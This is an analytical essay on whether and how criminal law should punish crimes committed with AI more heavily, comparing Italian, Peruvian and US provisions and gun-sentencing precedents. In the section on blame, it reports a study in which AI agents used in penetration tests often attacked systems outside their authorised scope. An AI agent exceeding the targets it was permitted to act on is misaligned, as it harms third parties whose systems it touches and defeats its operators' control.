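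A harsher sentence for using AI may also conflict with proportionality, the principle that a sentence should fit the seriousness of the crime and the offender's blame. Do and Selvadurai include proportional and consistent penalties among their tests of a good cybercrime law. Someone who spends six months learning to imitate a stranger's son has had six months in which to stop, while someone who clones the voice in five minutes may have acted on impulse. If anything, the easier crime shows less determination. Cost deterrence doesn't resolve this objection because it is a theory about incentives rather than blame. The best answer is that both callers know they are about to take someone's savings, but that is a reason to give them the same sentence.

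### Lower odds of capture

The argument from detection rests on an economic model. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people commit a crime if they expect to do better from it than from other uses of their time. In the model, an offender's expected satisfaction from a crime is

*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

where *p* is the probability of conviction, *Y* is the gain from the crime, *f* is the punishment expressed in money, and *U* turns money into satisfaction. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, this comes down to *Y* − *pf*. Deterrence then depends on the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity.

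Suppose fraudsters have a 10% chance of conviction and get a four-year sentence if convicted. The expected punishment is 0.4 years, or about five months. If AI cuts the chance of conviction to 5%, the expected punishment halves, and the sentence would have to double to eight years to restore it.

Doubling the sentence might not be enough to offset a lower chance of conviction. Becker notes that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the length of the sentence, and early statistics on seven serious crimes mostly supported this. In his model, this means that offenders like taking risks, so a small chance of eight years would deter them less than a larger chance of four. Becker also wanted the law to minimise the total loss to society, including the cost of prisons, which does not always mean keeping the chance of conviction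 multiplied by the sentence constant.

The formula also gives absurd results when hardly anyone gets caught. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of the perpetrators of romance-baiting scams. At that rate, a sentence would have to be at least 800 years long to match the expected punishment from a four-year sentence with a 10% chance of being caught. AI can't be the main reason so few are caught, because these operations still depend on human workers. Many operate from compounds in Southeast Asia whose managers buy protection from local authorities.

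Hong (2020), in *Cybercrime and Punishment*, models how higher penalties can lower the odds of conviction. In the model, security that stops an attack also produces the evidence for a prosecution, while a successful attack leaves too little evidence to convict anyone. Higher penalties make attackers put in more effort, so more attacks succeed and fewer lead to punishment. The result is theoretical, but AI seems a likely way for attackers to put in that extra effort.

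It is uncertain whether AI makes offenders harder to catch. The experiments measured whether people or software became suspicious, which is only indirectly related to arrests. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails based on public social media data as more realistic than ordinary phishing examples (4.17 against 3.77), and the emails aroused little suspicion. This gives some support to the argument from harm, because more people may fall for such emails, and a little to the argument from detection, because people who suspect nothing have nothing to report. Gressel and colleagues found that three automated content filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations they tested. They also point out that AI would let syndicates operate without the compounds that police can raid.

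But using AI can also create evidence. A voice-cloning service may have the customer's account, payment details and uploaded recordings, whereas a human mimic leaves no such records. A rule that increased the sentence for using AI would treat a fraudster who paid for the service with a personal credit card the same as one who ran the software offline and wiped the computer. If the concern is concealment, the law can punish that instead, as the "sophisticated means" enhancement already does.

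### More blame or less

Some facts about AI use bear on how much punishment someone deserves, although no experiment can measure that. Someone who clones a relative's voice for each of 12 victims has clearly planned the crime, but so has someone who rehearses 12 impressions, and a judge can already treat planning as a reason for a longer sentence.

Recklessness is a better argument. In the study by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 people using AI went outside the part of the network they had permission to attack, compared with 2 of the 20 without it. The AI group made 505 such attempts and the other group 8, although four people accounted for most of the 505. A criminal who uses an agent knowing that it tends to go beyond its target shows indifference to strangers whose systems it may damage, which is a good reason for a harsher punishment. That reason wouldn't apply to someone who used a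 chatbot to write a letter.

The arguments from blame and ease for punishing AI use more heavily are hard to combine, because the same act can't both show skill and careful preparation and be something anyone could do in five minutes. Either might be true of a particular defendant, which is a reason to let the judge decide whether AI use deserves more punishment.

AI use is also becoming a normal part of some crimes, whereas an aggravating factor is supposed to pick out the worse examples of an offence. From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 34 scam insiders about AI, and all of them said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish messages, translate and draft replies. In that business, an AI enhancement would no longer separate worse offenders from ordinary ones. It would raise fraud sentences generally, except for defendants whose use of AI the police failed to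 prove. A legislature that thinks fraud sentences are too short should raise them openly.

### Three questions for the voice-cloning case

Sanguineti (2025), in *Criminalidad en tiempos de ChatGPT*, offers a test that deals with several of these objections. Sanguineti, a law student on the staff of Peru's Congress, devised it to assess that country's new statute making AI use an aggravating factor. He asks three questions and requires a yes to all of them:

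1. Did AI contribute substantially to committing the crime, to its scale or to its concealment?
2. Did using AI raise the risk of harm, or the offender's prospect of getting away with it, beyond what existing law already covers?
3. Did AI make the crime harder to detect, trace or attribute, enough to justify more blame?

The test requires that the AI played a decisive role, not just a supporting one. To prevent double counting, the judge must also explain why the ordinary aggravating factors do not already cover what the AI added. The test is flawed because concealment comes up in all three questions, so a prosecutor who proves it once has largely answered all three. It is also odd to blame a defendant more because the case was hard to prove, unless the defendant chose the tool for that reason.

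In the $1.8 million voice-cloning fraud, the cloned voices probably contributed substantially to the crime. But fraudsters were posing as relatives in trouble long before cloning existed, so the prosecutor should still show that the voices mattered, perhaps with testimony from victims that they paid because they thought they heard their son. The caller's use of a chatbot was incidental if it only improved the script.

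The second question is harder for the prosecution. The cloned voices presumably made each call more likely to succeed, but the $1.8 million already includes the money from the successful calls. The federal identity theft statute probably adds two years for the impersonation. In a US court, the only thing left unpunished seems to be the risk to people who answered the phone and didn't pay. Sanguineti is more sympathetic to an increase for voice cloning, because he thinks traditional aggravating factors fail to reflect its danger.

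The answer to the third question depends on how the caller used the service. The caller's own voice is not on any recording, which makes identification harder. But if the caller opened the account in their own name, the service's records could make the case easier to prove than one against a mimic. On those facts, the caller does not meet Sanguineti's conditions and should get the ordinary sentence for a $1.8 million fraud.

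The outcome could differ for a caller who ran the software on a private computer, used it to call thousands of people at once and deleted the records. The answers to the first and third questions would then be yes. On the second, the judge would still have to explain why the intended loss and the increase for sophisticated means did not already cover the extra calls and the concealment.

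## The forms an AI-specific penalty can take

If using AI increases the penalty for only some crimes, a legislature can specify which ones in advance, by listing offences or setting conditions, or leave the choice to prosecutors, judges or a sentencing commission. Italy and Peru both wrote AI into their criminal codes in 2025 but made quite different choices. In the United States, the Justice Department asked for a heavier penalty when AI is used in any federal crime, and the commission that writes the sentencing guidelines published a related proposal but never adopted it.

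### Italy: an increase with conditions

Italy's Law 132/2025 has been in force since 10 October 2025. Vaccari (2025), in *Gli attuali profili penalistici dell’intelligenza artificiale alla luce della legge n. 132/2025*, explains that it added AI to the aggravating circumstances that apply to crimes in general. The offender must have committed the crime by means of an AI system, and at least one of three further conditions must hold:

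- the AI was an insidious means, because of its nature or the way the offender used it
- its use hindered public or private defence
- its use made the consequences of the crime worse.

A blackmailer who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a letter should meet none of these. The caller who cloned relatives' voices probably meets the first. Under the Italian code's general rule, an aggravating circumstance of this kind increases the sentence by up to a third, so a fraudster who would otherwise get three years could get four. The judge also weighs aggravating circumstances against mitigating ones and may add nothing.

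Vaccari calls the provision partly redundant. Italy's criminal code already allowed a higher sentence when an offender took advantage of a time, place or personal weakness that hinders defence, or made a crime's consequences worse, although courts rarely apply the second ground. He thinks the legislature wanted to stress that AI is dangerous. The overlap isn't complete, because a cloned voice is a tool the offender brings to the crime rather than an existing circumstance the offender exploits. But in many cases a judge could have imposed the same sentence before the law passed.

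For three offences, the law sets a heavier range without any of those conditions:

| Offence | Ordinary penalty | Penalty if committed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interfering with someone's political rights by violence, threats or deception | 1–5 years | 2–6 years |
| Manipulating the price of listed securities | 1–6 years and a fine of €20,000 to €5 million | 2–7 years and a fine of €25,000 to €6 million |
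| Manipulating the price of unlisted securities, or undermining public confidence in a bank's finances | 1–5 years | 2–7 years |

The case for this approach is that elections and markets are easy to harm on a large scale, so the legislature can reasonably assume that AI makes these crimes worse. That assumption is weaker for markets, where automated trading is already normal. If most manipulators come to use AI, the heavier range will become the usual penalty for market manipulation. The ranges are also a little odd, because Italian law ordinarily sets a higher maximum for manipulating listed securities than unlisted ones, but with AI the maximum is seven years for both.

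Some mentions of AI in the law do not increase a penalty. *Italy enacts comprehensive AI law that establishes human authorship requirement* (Apa and Marchisotti, 2025) lists a new copyright offence of unauthorised text and data mining with AI, alongside the deepfake offence. The wording Vaccari quotes covers copying or extraction "also" through AI systems, so doing either with an ordinary program would be the same offence.

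### Peru: any use of AI

Peru's law came first and has fewer limits. The Congreso de la República's *Ley que modifica el Código Penal, Decreto Legislativo 635* (2025), or Law 32314, appeared in the official gazette on 29 April 2025. It makes the use of AI "or similar or analogous technologies" a generic aggravating factor for any crime. It adds AI to the list of aggravating factors twice, once as "improper use" and once as use of any kind. The first entry seems redundant, since using AI to commit a crime is presumably always improper.

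In Peru, a generic aggravating factor keeps the sentence within the range for the offence but can still increase it substantially. Judges divide the range into thirds. The sentence belongs in the bottom third if there are no aggravating factors, the middle third if there are both aggravating and mitigating factors, and the top third if there are only aggravating factors. Ordinary fraud carries one to six years. A first offender, whose clean record counts as mitigation, would normally get between one year and two years eight months. If that offender used a chatbot to polish the fraudulent emails and the judge counts this as an aggravating factor, the range rises to between two years eight months and four years four months. Sanguineti's three-question test, which requires AI to have played a decisive role, would prevent this increase, but it is not in the statute.

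The law does guard against double counting. A judge may not use a generic factor if the legislature has already used the same feature to define the offence or to punish it more heavily. This matters because the law also names AI in several specific offences, with different effects:

- **Fraud.** Manipulating someone's voice, image or movements with AI, and causing the victim a financial loss, is now aggravated fraud, with four to eight years in prison.
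- **Defamation.** AI-generated content that damages someone's reputation carries one to three years, the same as defamation through a book or the press.
- **Child sexual abuse images.** The offence now mentions deepfakes and other AI-generated content, but the penalty of six to ten years is the same with or without AI.
- **Computer crimes.** For any offence in Peru's separate computer-crime statute, the judge can go up to a third above the legal maximum, so a limit of eight years becomes ten years and eight months.

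The fraud provision may change little in a serious case like that of the voice-cloning caller. Peruvian law already treated fraud against several victims as aggravated, so a caller with 12 victims probably faced four to eight years anyway. The provision matters most for someone who clones one voice and cheats one person, because it raises the minimum sentence from one year to four. Brazil was more cautious in a law of the same month. It raised the penalty by half for psychological violence against women if the offender used AI or any other technology to alter the victim's image or voice. The increase is therefore limited to a particular kind of deception and applies whether the offender used AI or older editing software.

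Neither Italy nor Peru seems to have had a widely reported conviction in which the increased penalty for using AI affected the sentence. This is unsurprising because a heavier penalty can apply only to crimes committed after it came into force, and those cases take time to reach judgment. Vaccari, writing two months after the Italian law took effect, said that only court decisions would show whether it kept punishment proportionate.

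### Higher maximums and extra charges

Two bills in the US Congress would raise the maximum penalty when an offender uses AI. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which Ted Lieu and Neal Dunn introduced in November 2025, would raise it for mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud and money laundering. The QUIET Act would double the maximum penalties under the federal robocall law for callers who use AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

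A higher maximum sentence is a good way to show disapproval, but it affects few sentences because it matters only when judges are already reaching the existing limit. Even in the Hong Kong deepfake fraud, the top of VonCannon's range was about ten years, half the existing limit for wire fraud. A higher maximum also protects defendants procedurally, because the US Constitution requires a jury to find, beyond reasonable doubt, any fact other than a previous conviction that raises the maximum sentence. Prosecutors would therefore have to prove the use of AI to the jury.

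States can also create a separate offence that prosecutors charge alongside the main one. In April 2025, New Jersey made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to produce a deepfake for use in certain other crimes. This approach gives prosecutors most of the power, since they can add the extra count, drop it or trade it for a guilty plea. Utah's 2024 aggravating factor gives judges more discretion.

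Congress has also passed a law that explicitly covers deepfakes but does not punish them more heavily than real images. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Guidelines for United States Courts* (2025) summarises, publishing an intimate image of an adult without consent carries up to two years in prison whether the image is real or a "digital forgery". The maximum for images of minors is three years in both cases. This closes a gap in the law without requiring Congress to decide whether a fake is worse than a real photograph.

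### Bans on tools

A ban on a tool lets the police act before anyone has used it to hurt someone. The U.S. Department of Justice (2024) made a similar argument about pill presses, the machines that drug dealers use to make counterfeit tablets. If agents raid a workshop early, they may find a press but few drugs, and a sentence based on the quantity of drugs will understate how serious the operation was. The same could be true of a fraudster arrested with 12 cloned voices and a list of phone numbers before making the first call.

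The best candidate for a ban is a tool with almost no lawful use. In February 2025 the UK government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which included an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model made or adapted to generate images of child sexual abuse, punishable by up to five years in prison. The images were already illegal. The new offence was aimed at people who adapt a model and pass it on, perhaps without keeping any images. Even this ban could catch legitimate users, because a developer may need to check whether its own model can produce such images. The government later proposed letting authorised organisations run those tests.

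Voice cloning is a poor candidate for an AI-specific penalty because it has many lawful uses. England already has a better rule in the Fraud Act 2006, which makes it a crime to possess any "article", including a computer program, for use in fraud, with a maximum sentence of five years. Making or supplying one for that purpose carries a maximum of ten years. Prosecutors must prove the connection with fraud, which protects lawful users, and the rule covers forged letterheads as well as cloned voices.

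### The Justice Department's request

The US federal sentencing guidelines set out increases mainly in Chapter Two, which has those for particular offences, and Chapter Three, which has those that can apply to any offence. The increase for sophisticated means is in Chapter Two, in the guidelines for fraud and some tax offences, and the money laundering guideline has a similar provision.

In July 2024 the Justice Department asked the Sentencing Commission to consider an AI enhancement in Chapter Three. It would apply if the defendant used AI while preparing or committing a crime or trying to avoid arrest. The Department said that, unlike the increase for sophisticated means, the enhancement would cover all offences and would not require the use of AI to be sophisticated. Unlike the existing increase for using a "special skill", it would not require the defendant to have any skill. The Department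 did not say how many levels it wanted. It thought that even an early version would send a "valuable early signal" to offenders.

This was much broader than Monaco's promise five months earlier, which covered only crimes that AI had made significantly more dangerous. The Department repeated her words in its letter but left that condition out of the enhancement it requested. A tax evader who used a chatbot to draft a false invoice would have received the same increase as someone who used an AI agent to attack a hospital.

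The Department was more careful about guns in that letter. It complained that the drug guideline gave the same two-level increase to a dealer with a six-bullet gun and a dealer with a converted machine gun, and it asked for separate increases based on how dangerous the gun was. It could have asked for something similar for AI.

One practical argument for a broad enhancement is that conditions make an enhancement harder to prove. In the same letter, the Department described a recent two-level increase for selling counterfeit pills containing fentanyl, which applied only if the dealer had "represented" or "marketed" them as genuine medicine. In its first two months, courts applied it to one defendant. The Department thought this was probably because of the wording, since dealers say little and rely on the pills' appearance. Two months is a short trial, but a legislature that adds conditions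 should still expect fewer people to receive the enhancement.

### The Commission's proposal

The Commission took up the subject in August 2025 and published its proposal in December, by which time it was trying to answer two opposing complaints. Some members of the public had complained that judges were applying the sophisticated-means increase because of commonplace technologies. The Justice Department wanted the Commission to replace the separate provisions with one broader adjustment in Chapter Three.

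The Commission published two versions. One would have replaced the five existing provisions with a Chapter Three adjustment for sophisticated means, covering all offences. The adjustment would have added two levels, possibly with a minimum offence level of 12. The other would have kept the existing provisions in place and updated them. Both used the same new definition, under which a defendant had to commit or conceal the crime with "a greater level of complexity than typical for an offense of that nature". Using "advanced or emerging technologies" was one way to meet that definition, and the Commission asked for views on limiting this to use "in ways not routinely employed by everyday users", or to use in a more specialised, elaborate or unusual way than an ordinary user would.

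The proposal never mentioned AI, so it was closer to a neutral aggravating factor than to the enhancement the Department had requested in 2024. The caller's cloned voices would have counted only if a judge found them unusually complex. Sentencing Matters' *The U.S. Sentencing Commission’s Proposed 2026 Guideline Amendments* described the new definition as narrower, but with a potentially broader reach if it moved to Chapter Three. It is clearly right about the reach, but whether the definition is narrower is debatable, because the existing test requires conduct that is "especially complex or especially intricate", which sounds harder to meet than "greater than typical".

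The word "typical" would also have made the same tool count in some crimes and not in others. Gressel and colleagues found that scam workers already use ChatGPT routinely, so using it would not make a romance scam more complex than usual, though it might make a burglary more complex. That seems sensible, but it requires judges to know how criminals normally work.

To limit overlap, the proposed Chapter Three adjustment barred judges from adding levels for sophisticated means based solely on conduct that had already led to an increase for special skill or obstruction of justice. The Commission also asked what to do about 13 existing provisions that raise the offence level for using a computer, one of which it has since deleted for lack of use. The guidelines therefore already contained technology-specific increases, although these are tied to particular offences such as sex crimes and drug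 dealing.

### What the critics said

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Comment on Proposed 2026 Amendments* (2026) includes submissions from the Justice Department and the federal defenders, who represent people who cannot afford a lawyer. Two other organisations made the clearest arguments against the technology wording.

The first was the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, which gave the definition "two cheers" in its *Proposed Amendments to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2026). It agreed that fraud deserves a longer sentence if the offender's methods increase its scale or make it harder to detect. But it suspected that "advanced or emerging technologies" meant AI, and thought the Commission should say so and explain why AI makes a difference. It preferred a rule that names AI, even if the rule would clearly become outdated, to broader wording that could lengthen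 a future fraudster's sentence for driving a newly fuel-efficient car.

The car is a weak example because the definition required complexity, and a car would not make a fraud more complex. The Foundation's broader point is stronger, because a judge could easily read the wording to mean that new technology is complex in itself, without anyone having to show that it made the crime worse. If the wording named AI, the Commission would at least have to produce evidence about AI.

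The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) opposed the definition altogether. NACDL's *Comments to the US Sentencing Commission on Proposed 2025-2026 Amendments* (2026) made four main objections:

1. There is no agreed picture of a "typical" fraud, so judges would have nothing to measure complexity against and similar defendants would get different sentences.
2. Judges are not trained to say which technologies are emerging. NACDL added that the average federal judge is about 67 years old, while the median defendant sentenced to prison is 35.
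3. An unusual use of technology shows creativity, which is not the same as blame.
4. If sophistication matters this much, Congress should create an aggravated offence and juries should decide whether the prosecution has proved it.

The first objection is the most serious, and it would be especially strong for AI because what is typical changes so quickly. The point about age is weaker, since judges regularly decide technical disputes with the help of experts. The third objection is right about blame, but a sentence reflects more than blame, and a clever method may also reach more victims. US courts have generally let judges, rather than juries, find the facts that affect an advisory guideline range, so NACDL was arguing for a change in the law.

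NACDL also showed how much a small enhancement can matter. A first offender who steals less than $6,500 may start at offence level 6, which carries zero to six months and allows probation. The increase for sophisticated means raises the level to at least 12, which carries 10 to 16 months and makes prison much more likely. That minimum already applies to fraud, but the Chapter Three version of the proposal could have extended it to every federal offence.

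### The decision in April 2026

The Commission did not adopt either version. The transcript of the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Public Meeting* (2026) on 16 April shows that it adopted seven amendments, on fentanyl, inflation, multiple counts, little-used enhancements, sentencing options, recent legislation and technical corrections. Nobody proposed a vote on sophisticated means. The official text, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), takes effect on 1 November 2026. It raises the dollar thresholds in the fraud guideline but keeps the increase for sophisticated means. Some law-firm alerts have described the December proposals as adopted, which is wrong for sophisticated means.

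Bishop (2026), in *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda*, correctly listed the sophisticated means proposal among those the Commission left out, but wrongly called it the "elimination" of the enhancement. One version of the proposal would have replaced the existing provisions with something that covered more crimes, and the other would have kept them.

The Commissioners gave no reason for leaving the proposal out. The voting rules may have played a part, because publishing a proposal takes three votes but adopting one takes four. The Commission had five voting members, so two opponents could have blocked the proposal. According to Steptoe's *The Inflation Adjustment 2026 Sentencing Amendments Explained*, the Commission will not return in the same amendment cycle to the major proposals it left out. It can try again in a later cycle. In the meantime, federal judges can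 still add two levels for a fraud that uses AI, but only if they find it especially complex or intricate.

At the same meeting, the Commission did move ahead with a sentencing increase for drones, voting to publish a Chapter Three adjustment with several tiers and inviting comments until 18 June 2026. Congress had ordered it in December 2025 to "substantially increase" the sentencing range for all offences involving the use of a drone. Unlike the sophisticated-means proposal, this one names the technology and covers every type of crime. Congress could order the same for AI, which would leave the Commission little choice about whether to act, although it could still use tiers to separate dangerous uses from trivial ones.

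### Who decides, and who can change the rule

The choice of form matters most if the legislature is wrong about AI. Judges can depart from a sentencing guideline and the Commission can amend it the following year, whereas a statutory minimum remains in force until the legislature repeals it. Because the evidence on AI and crime is changing so fast, the more flexible forms have a clear advantage.

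| Form and example | Who decides | How far the sentence moves | How easily the rule can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General factor with conditions (Italy) | Judge, within conditions set by the legislature | Up to a third more, or nothing if mitigation balances it | New statute |
| General factor for any use (Peru) | Judge, who must first find that the offender used AI | Into a higher third of the existing range | New statute |
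| Heavier range for named offences (Italy, Peru) | Legislature sets the range; prosecutor chooses the charge | Minimum rises from one year to two in Italy, and from one to four for fraud in Peru | New statute |
| Higher maximum (Peru's computer crimes, the US bills) | Legislature sets the limit; judge decides whether to use it | Up to a third above the old maximum in Peru; often no change in practice | New statute |
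| Separate offence (New Jersey) | Prosecutor, then the court | Up to five years for the extra count | New statute |
| Ban on a tool (the UK bill) | Legislature names the tool; prosecutor brings the charge | Up to five years, even if nobody has used the tool | New statute |
| Guideline increase (the US proposal on sophisticated means) | Commission writes it; judge applies it and may depart from it | Two levels, or roughly a quarter longer, but much more for minor offences if there is a minimum level | Four votes on the Commission, unless Congress objects |
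| Guideline increase ordered by Congress (US drones) | Congress requires it; Commission sets the size; judge may depart from it | "Substantially", in tiers | Commission can adjust the tiers; only Congress can withdraw the order |

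## Defining "use of AI"

Every AI-specific penalty needs wording that defines which uses of AI bring the heavier sentence. An increase for any use of AI would apply to almost every fraudster who uses email, while an increase only for cloning a real person's voice would apply to far fewer people, mostly the ones lawmakers had in mind. American courts have spent decades on a similar problem with guns, and their decisions show how much a defendant's punishment can depend on one verb in the statute.

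### Using a gun

Section 924(c) of the US federal criminal code adds a mandatory prison term when someone commits a violent or drug-trafficking crime with a gun. It now covers anyone who "uses or carries a firearm" during and in relation to the crime, or who possesses one "in furtherance of" it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Mandatory Minimum Sentencing* (2015) describes repeated Supreme Court litigation over the section and regular amendments since Congress passed it in 1968. The difficulty has been deciding what counts as using a gun, since there is rarely any doubt that the object is one.

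In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the defendant had offered an undercover officer an automatic weapon in exchange for cocaine. The U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that this was "use" of the gun, even though it served as payment rather than as a weapon. The statute's words "in relation to" limited this reading by excluding a gun that was present by accident or coincidence. Justice Scalia objected in dissent that someone who asks whether you use a cane wants to know whether you walk with one, not whether you display an antique in the hall. An AI law with the same verb would raise the same question about a hacker who trades access to a chatbot account for stolen passwords.

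Two years later, in *Bailey v. United States* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court considered drug dealers who had kept guns but done nothing with them. Police had found Roland Bailey's loaded pistol in his locked car trunk and Candisha Robinson's unloaded one in a locked trunk in her bedroom closet. The appeals court had upheld both convictions because the guns were accessible and close to drugs or drug money. The justices unanimously reversed, holding that "use" required active employment, such as firing, displaying or trading the gun, or mentioning it to influence the deal. Storing a gun was not enough, even if it made the owner feel safer. Hiding it nearby for an expected confrontation was not enough either, because judges would then have to decide how near the gun had to be and whether it mattered when the dealer had put it there.

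On that reading, a fraudster who owns voice-cloning software but makes every call in their own voice has not used AI.

Prosecutors could still charge dealers with carrying a gun. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court held that carrying included having a handgun locked in the glove compartment of a truck in which the defendant was transporting marijuana. Later that year, Congress responded to *Bailey* by adding possession "in furtherance of" the crime to the statute. Appeals courts interpreted the new phrase with lists of factors, including whether the gun was loaded and how close it was to the drugs. The appeals court in *Bailey* had used a similar list but dropped it, partly because it produced contradictory results.

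It makes some sense to punish a drug dealer for driving around with a pistol, because the pistol creates a danger before anyone touches it. A similar rule for AI would be absurd, because modern phones contain AI and the rule would cover anyone who commits a crime with one in their pocket.

In *Watson v. United States* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a person who trades drugs for a gun does not "use" the gun, even though *Smith* had held that a person who trades a gun for drugs does. The Court acknowledged the tension with *Smith* but said that Congress should amend the statute rather than have judges stretch its words. Justice Ginsburg agreed with the result in a separate opinion, but said that the distinction made "scant sense" and that *Smith* was wrong.

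In *Dean v. United States* (2009), the defendant's gun went off while he was taking cash during a bank robbery. The statute sets a higher minimum sentence if the firearm "is discharged", and the Court applied it even though Dean hadn't meant to fire. The Court noted that Congress had used the passive voice, which describes an event without specifying who caused it or why. A drafter who writes "if AI is used" instead of "if the defendant knowingly uses AI" therefore risks covering defendants who didn't know AI was involved.

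### The crux of the crime

The most useful precedent for AI is an identity theft case. David Dubin helped run a company that billed Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, for psychological testing. One $338 bill overstated the qualifications of the employee who did the testing, which was healthcare fraud. Because the bill also included the patient's Medicaid number, prosecutors charged Dubin with aggravated identity theft as well, which carries a mandatory two-year prison sentence.

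The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that charge in *Dubin v. United States* (2023). The government had argued that the number only had to help the fraud in some way. On that reading, the Court said, a waiter who served flank steak but charged a customer's card for filet mignon would be an identity thief. The Court required the misuse of identity to be "at the crux of what makes the conduct criminal". A pharmacist who opens a bank account in a patient's name meets that test, but an ambulance company that inflates its mileage doesn't, even though its bills contain patients' names.

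The voice-cloning caller from earlier sections should also meet it, because the caller lied about who was calling. Everdell and Lowenthal (2024), in *The DOJ Cracks Down on AI-Powered Crimes*, are less sure about a fraudster who fakes an endorsement of a worthless crypto token by a celebrity such as the basketball player LeBron James. They point out that some appeals courts have required defendants to pose as the other person or claim to act for them. The fraudster claims only that James likes the token. But the fraudster does present a fake recording as James himself, and James is paid to endorse products, so the charge seems stronger than they suggest.

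An AI law could not simply copy the *Dubin* test, because AI is almost never what makes conduct criminal. The caller committed a crime by lying for money, and would have committed the same crime by doing a good impression instead of using AI. Read literally, a "crux" requirement would exclude every AI-enabled fraud. A better test is whether the crime depended on AI for its success, scale or concealment, which is close to Sanguineti's requirement that AI play a decisive role.

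Even the adjusted test would leave hard cases. Justice Gorsuch agreed that Dubin should win but thought the identity theft statute was too vague for any test to fix. Dubin's own case partly supports that worry, since the false bill misstated who was qualified to do the testing, though not whose Medicaid number it was.

### Four triggers applied to five facts

The AI provisions and proposals in the previous section use very different triggers:

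- The U.S. Department of Justice suggested an increase if the defendant used AI "during the commission of an offense", while preparing for it, or "in an attempt to avoid apprehension".
- Italy requires that the offender committed the crime by means of an AI system, and that the AI was an "insidious means", hindered public or private defence, or worsened the consequences.
- Peru covers the use of AI "or similar or analogous technologies".
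- The U.S. Sentencing Commission proposed a greater level of complexity than is typical for the offence, which could come from advanced or emerging technologies used "in ways not routinely employed by everyday users".

The differences are clearest when we imagine a single fraudster and vary what the software did. The answers below assume that each tool counts as AI.

| What the AI did | U.S. Department of Justice | Italy | Peru | U.S. Sentencing Commission |
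|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the spelling in a fraudulent letter | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Translated the letter into the victim's language | Yes | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Cloned the voice of the victim's son | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the fraud provision | Depends on the final wording |
| Worked as an agent that found and contacted victims | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably, for now |
| Filtered spam from the fraudster's inbox | Arguable | No | Arguable | No |

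The Department's trigger and Peru's both apply to the spell-checker as much as to the agent. Because the Department's also covers preparation, a bank robber who looked up the branch's opening hours and read an AI-written answer at the top of the search results would meet it. Even the spam filter might count, because the Department's description has no equivalent of "in relation to", the words that excluded coincidence in *Smith*. A sensible judge would probably say that the fraudster didn't "use" a filter running in the background, but it would be better if the description didn't leave that to the judge.

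Italy's trigger produces the most sensible results on these facts. Its weak point is the third condition, that AI made the consequences worse, because the law doesn't specify what a court should compare them with. If a fraudster who speaks no Japanese uses translation software to cheat someone in Japan, the consequences are much worse than if the fraudster had sent the letter in Italian, but the same as if the fraudster had hired a translator. Similarly, whether the agent that finds victims meets the condition depends on whether the alternative is one person with a phone or a room full of callers.

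The Commission's alternative wording, which asked whether the use was more specialised, elaborate or unusual than an ordinary user's, could give the opposite answer on voice cloning. The first version might cover it, because most everyday users do not routinely clone other people's voices. The second might not, because the fraudster uploaded a recording and typed some text, as any customer of the service would. Everdell and Lowenthal make a similar point about the existing increases for sophisticated means and special skill, which may not cover someone who only types a simple prompt. A prosecutor could reply that fraud is itself an unusual way to use a voice-cloning service, but by that reasoning every criminal use of a new tool would count as sophisticated.

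### What counts as AI

A narrower definition of AI may not solve these problems. Italy's law uses the definition in the EU's AI Act, which describes a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. That includes voice cloners and coding agents, but also most modern spam filters, which learn from examples to recognize junk mail.

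A spell-checker that looks up each word in a fixed list is not AI under the EU definition, because people wrote all its rules, but one that predicts the intended word from the rest of the sentence probably is. If any use of AI is enough, two fraudsters who send identical letters could be punished differently because only one of them had the predictive spell-checker. No definition of AI can avoid this, since harmless and dangerous tools often run on the same type of model.

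Peru's phrase "similar or analogous technologies" prevents defendants from escaping on a technicality, but it leaves unclear in what respect the technology must be similar. Photo-editing software could count because it produces similar fakes, and an old-fashioned automatic dialler could count because it reaches a similar number of people. Peru's criminal code forbids judges from setting penalties by analogy. Lawyers can distinguish that from applying a statute that itself includes analogous cases, but the distinction would do little to help a defendant work out in advance what the law covers.

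The Commission left "advanced or emerging technologies" undefined and asked the public whether it should add guidance. A definition matters much less if whether a rule applies depends on what the technology did. For example, a rule about imitating a real person's voice works without anyone deciding whether the software was AI.

### What the defendant must know

Someone can use AI without realising it. A fraudster might buy AI-generated voice messages from a supplier and assume that an actor recorded them, or might not know that a bulk-email service uses AI to choose the best time to send each message. If the law increases the penalty because using AI makes an offender more blameworthy, the increase shouldn't apply to offenders who didn't know they were using it.

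The gun cases offer several options for what a defendant must know or intend. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Firearms—Possession in Furtherance of Crime of Violence or Drug Trafficking Crime*, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knowingly possessed the gun. Under *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), an accomplice must know about the gun early enough to back out. But *Dean* held robbers responsible for an accidental shot.

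Federal drug sentencing goes further. The guideline, quoted in a footnote to the Department's letter, adds levels if a weapon was present, unless any link between it and the crime is "clearly improbable". The guideline's example of an unconnected weapon is an unloaded hunting rifle in the defendant's closet. This presumption is tolerable for guns because few people take one to a drug deal for an innocent reason. An equivalent rule for AI would presume a link from the presence of software that almost everyone has, and defendants would have to show that it had nothing to do with the crime.

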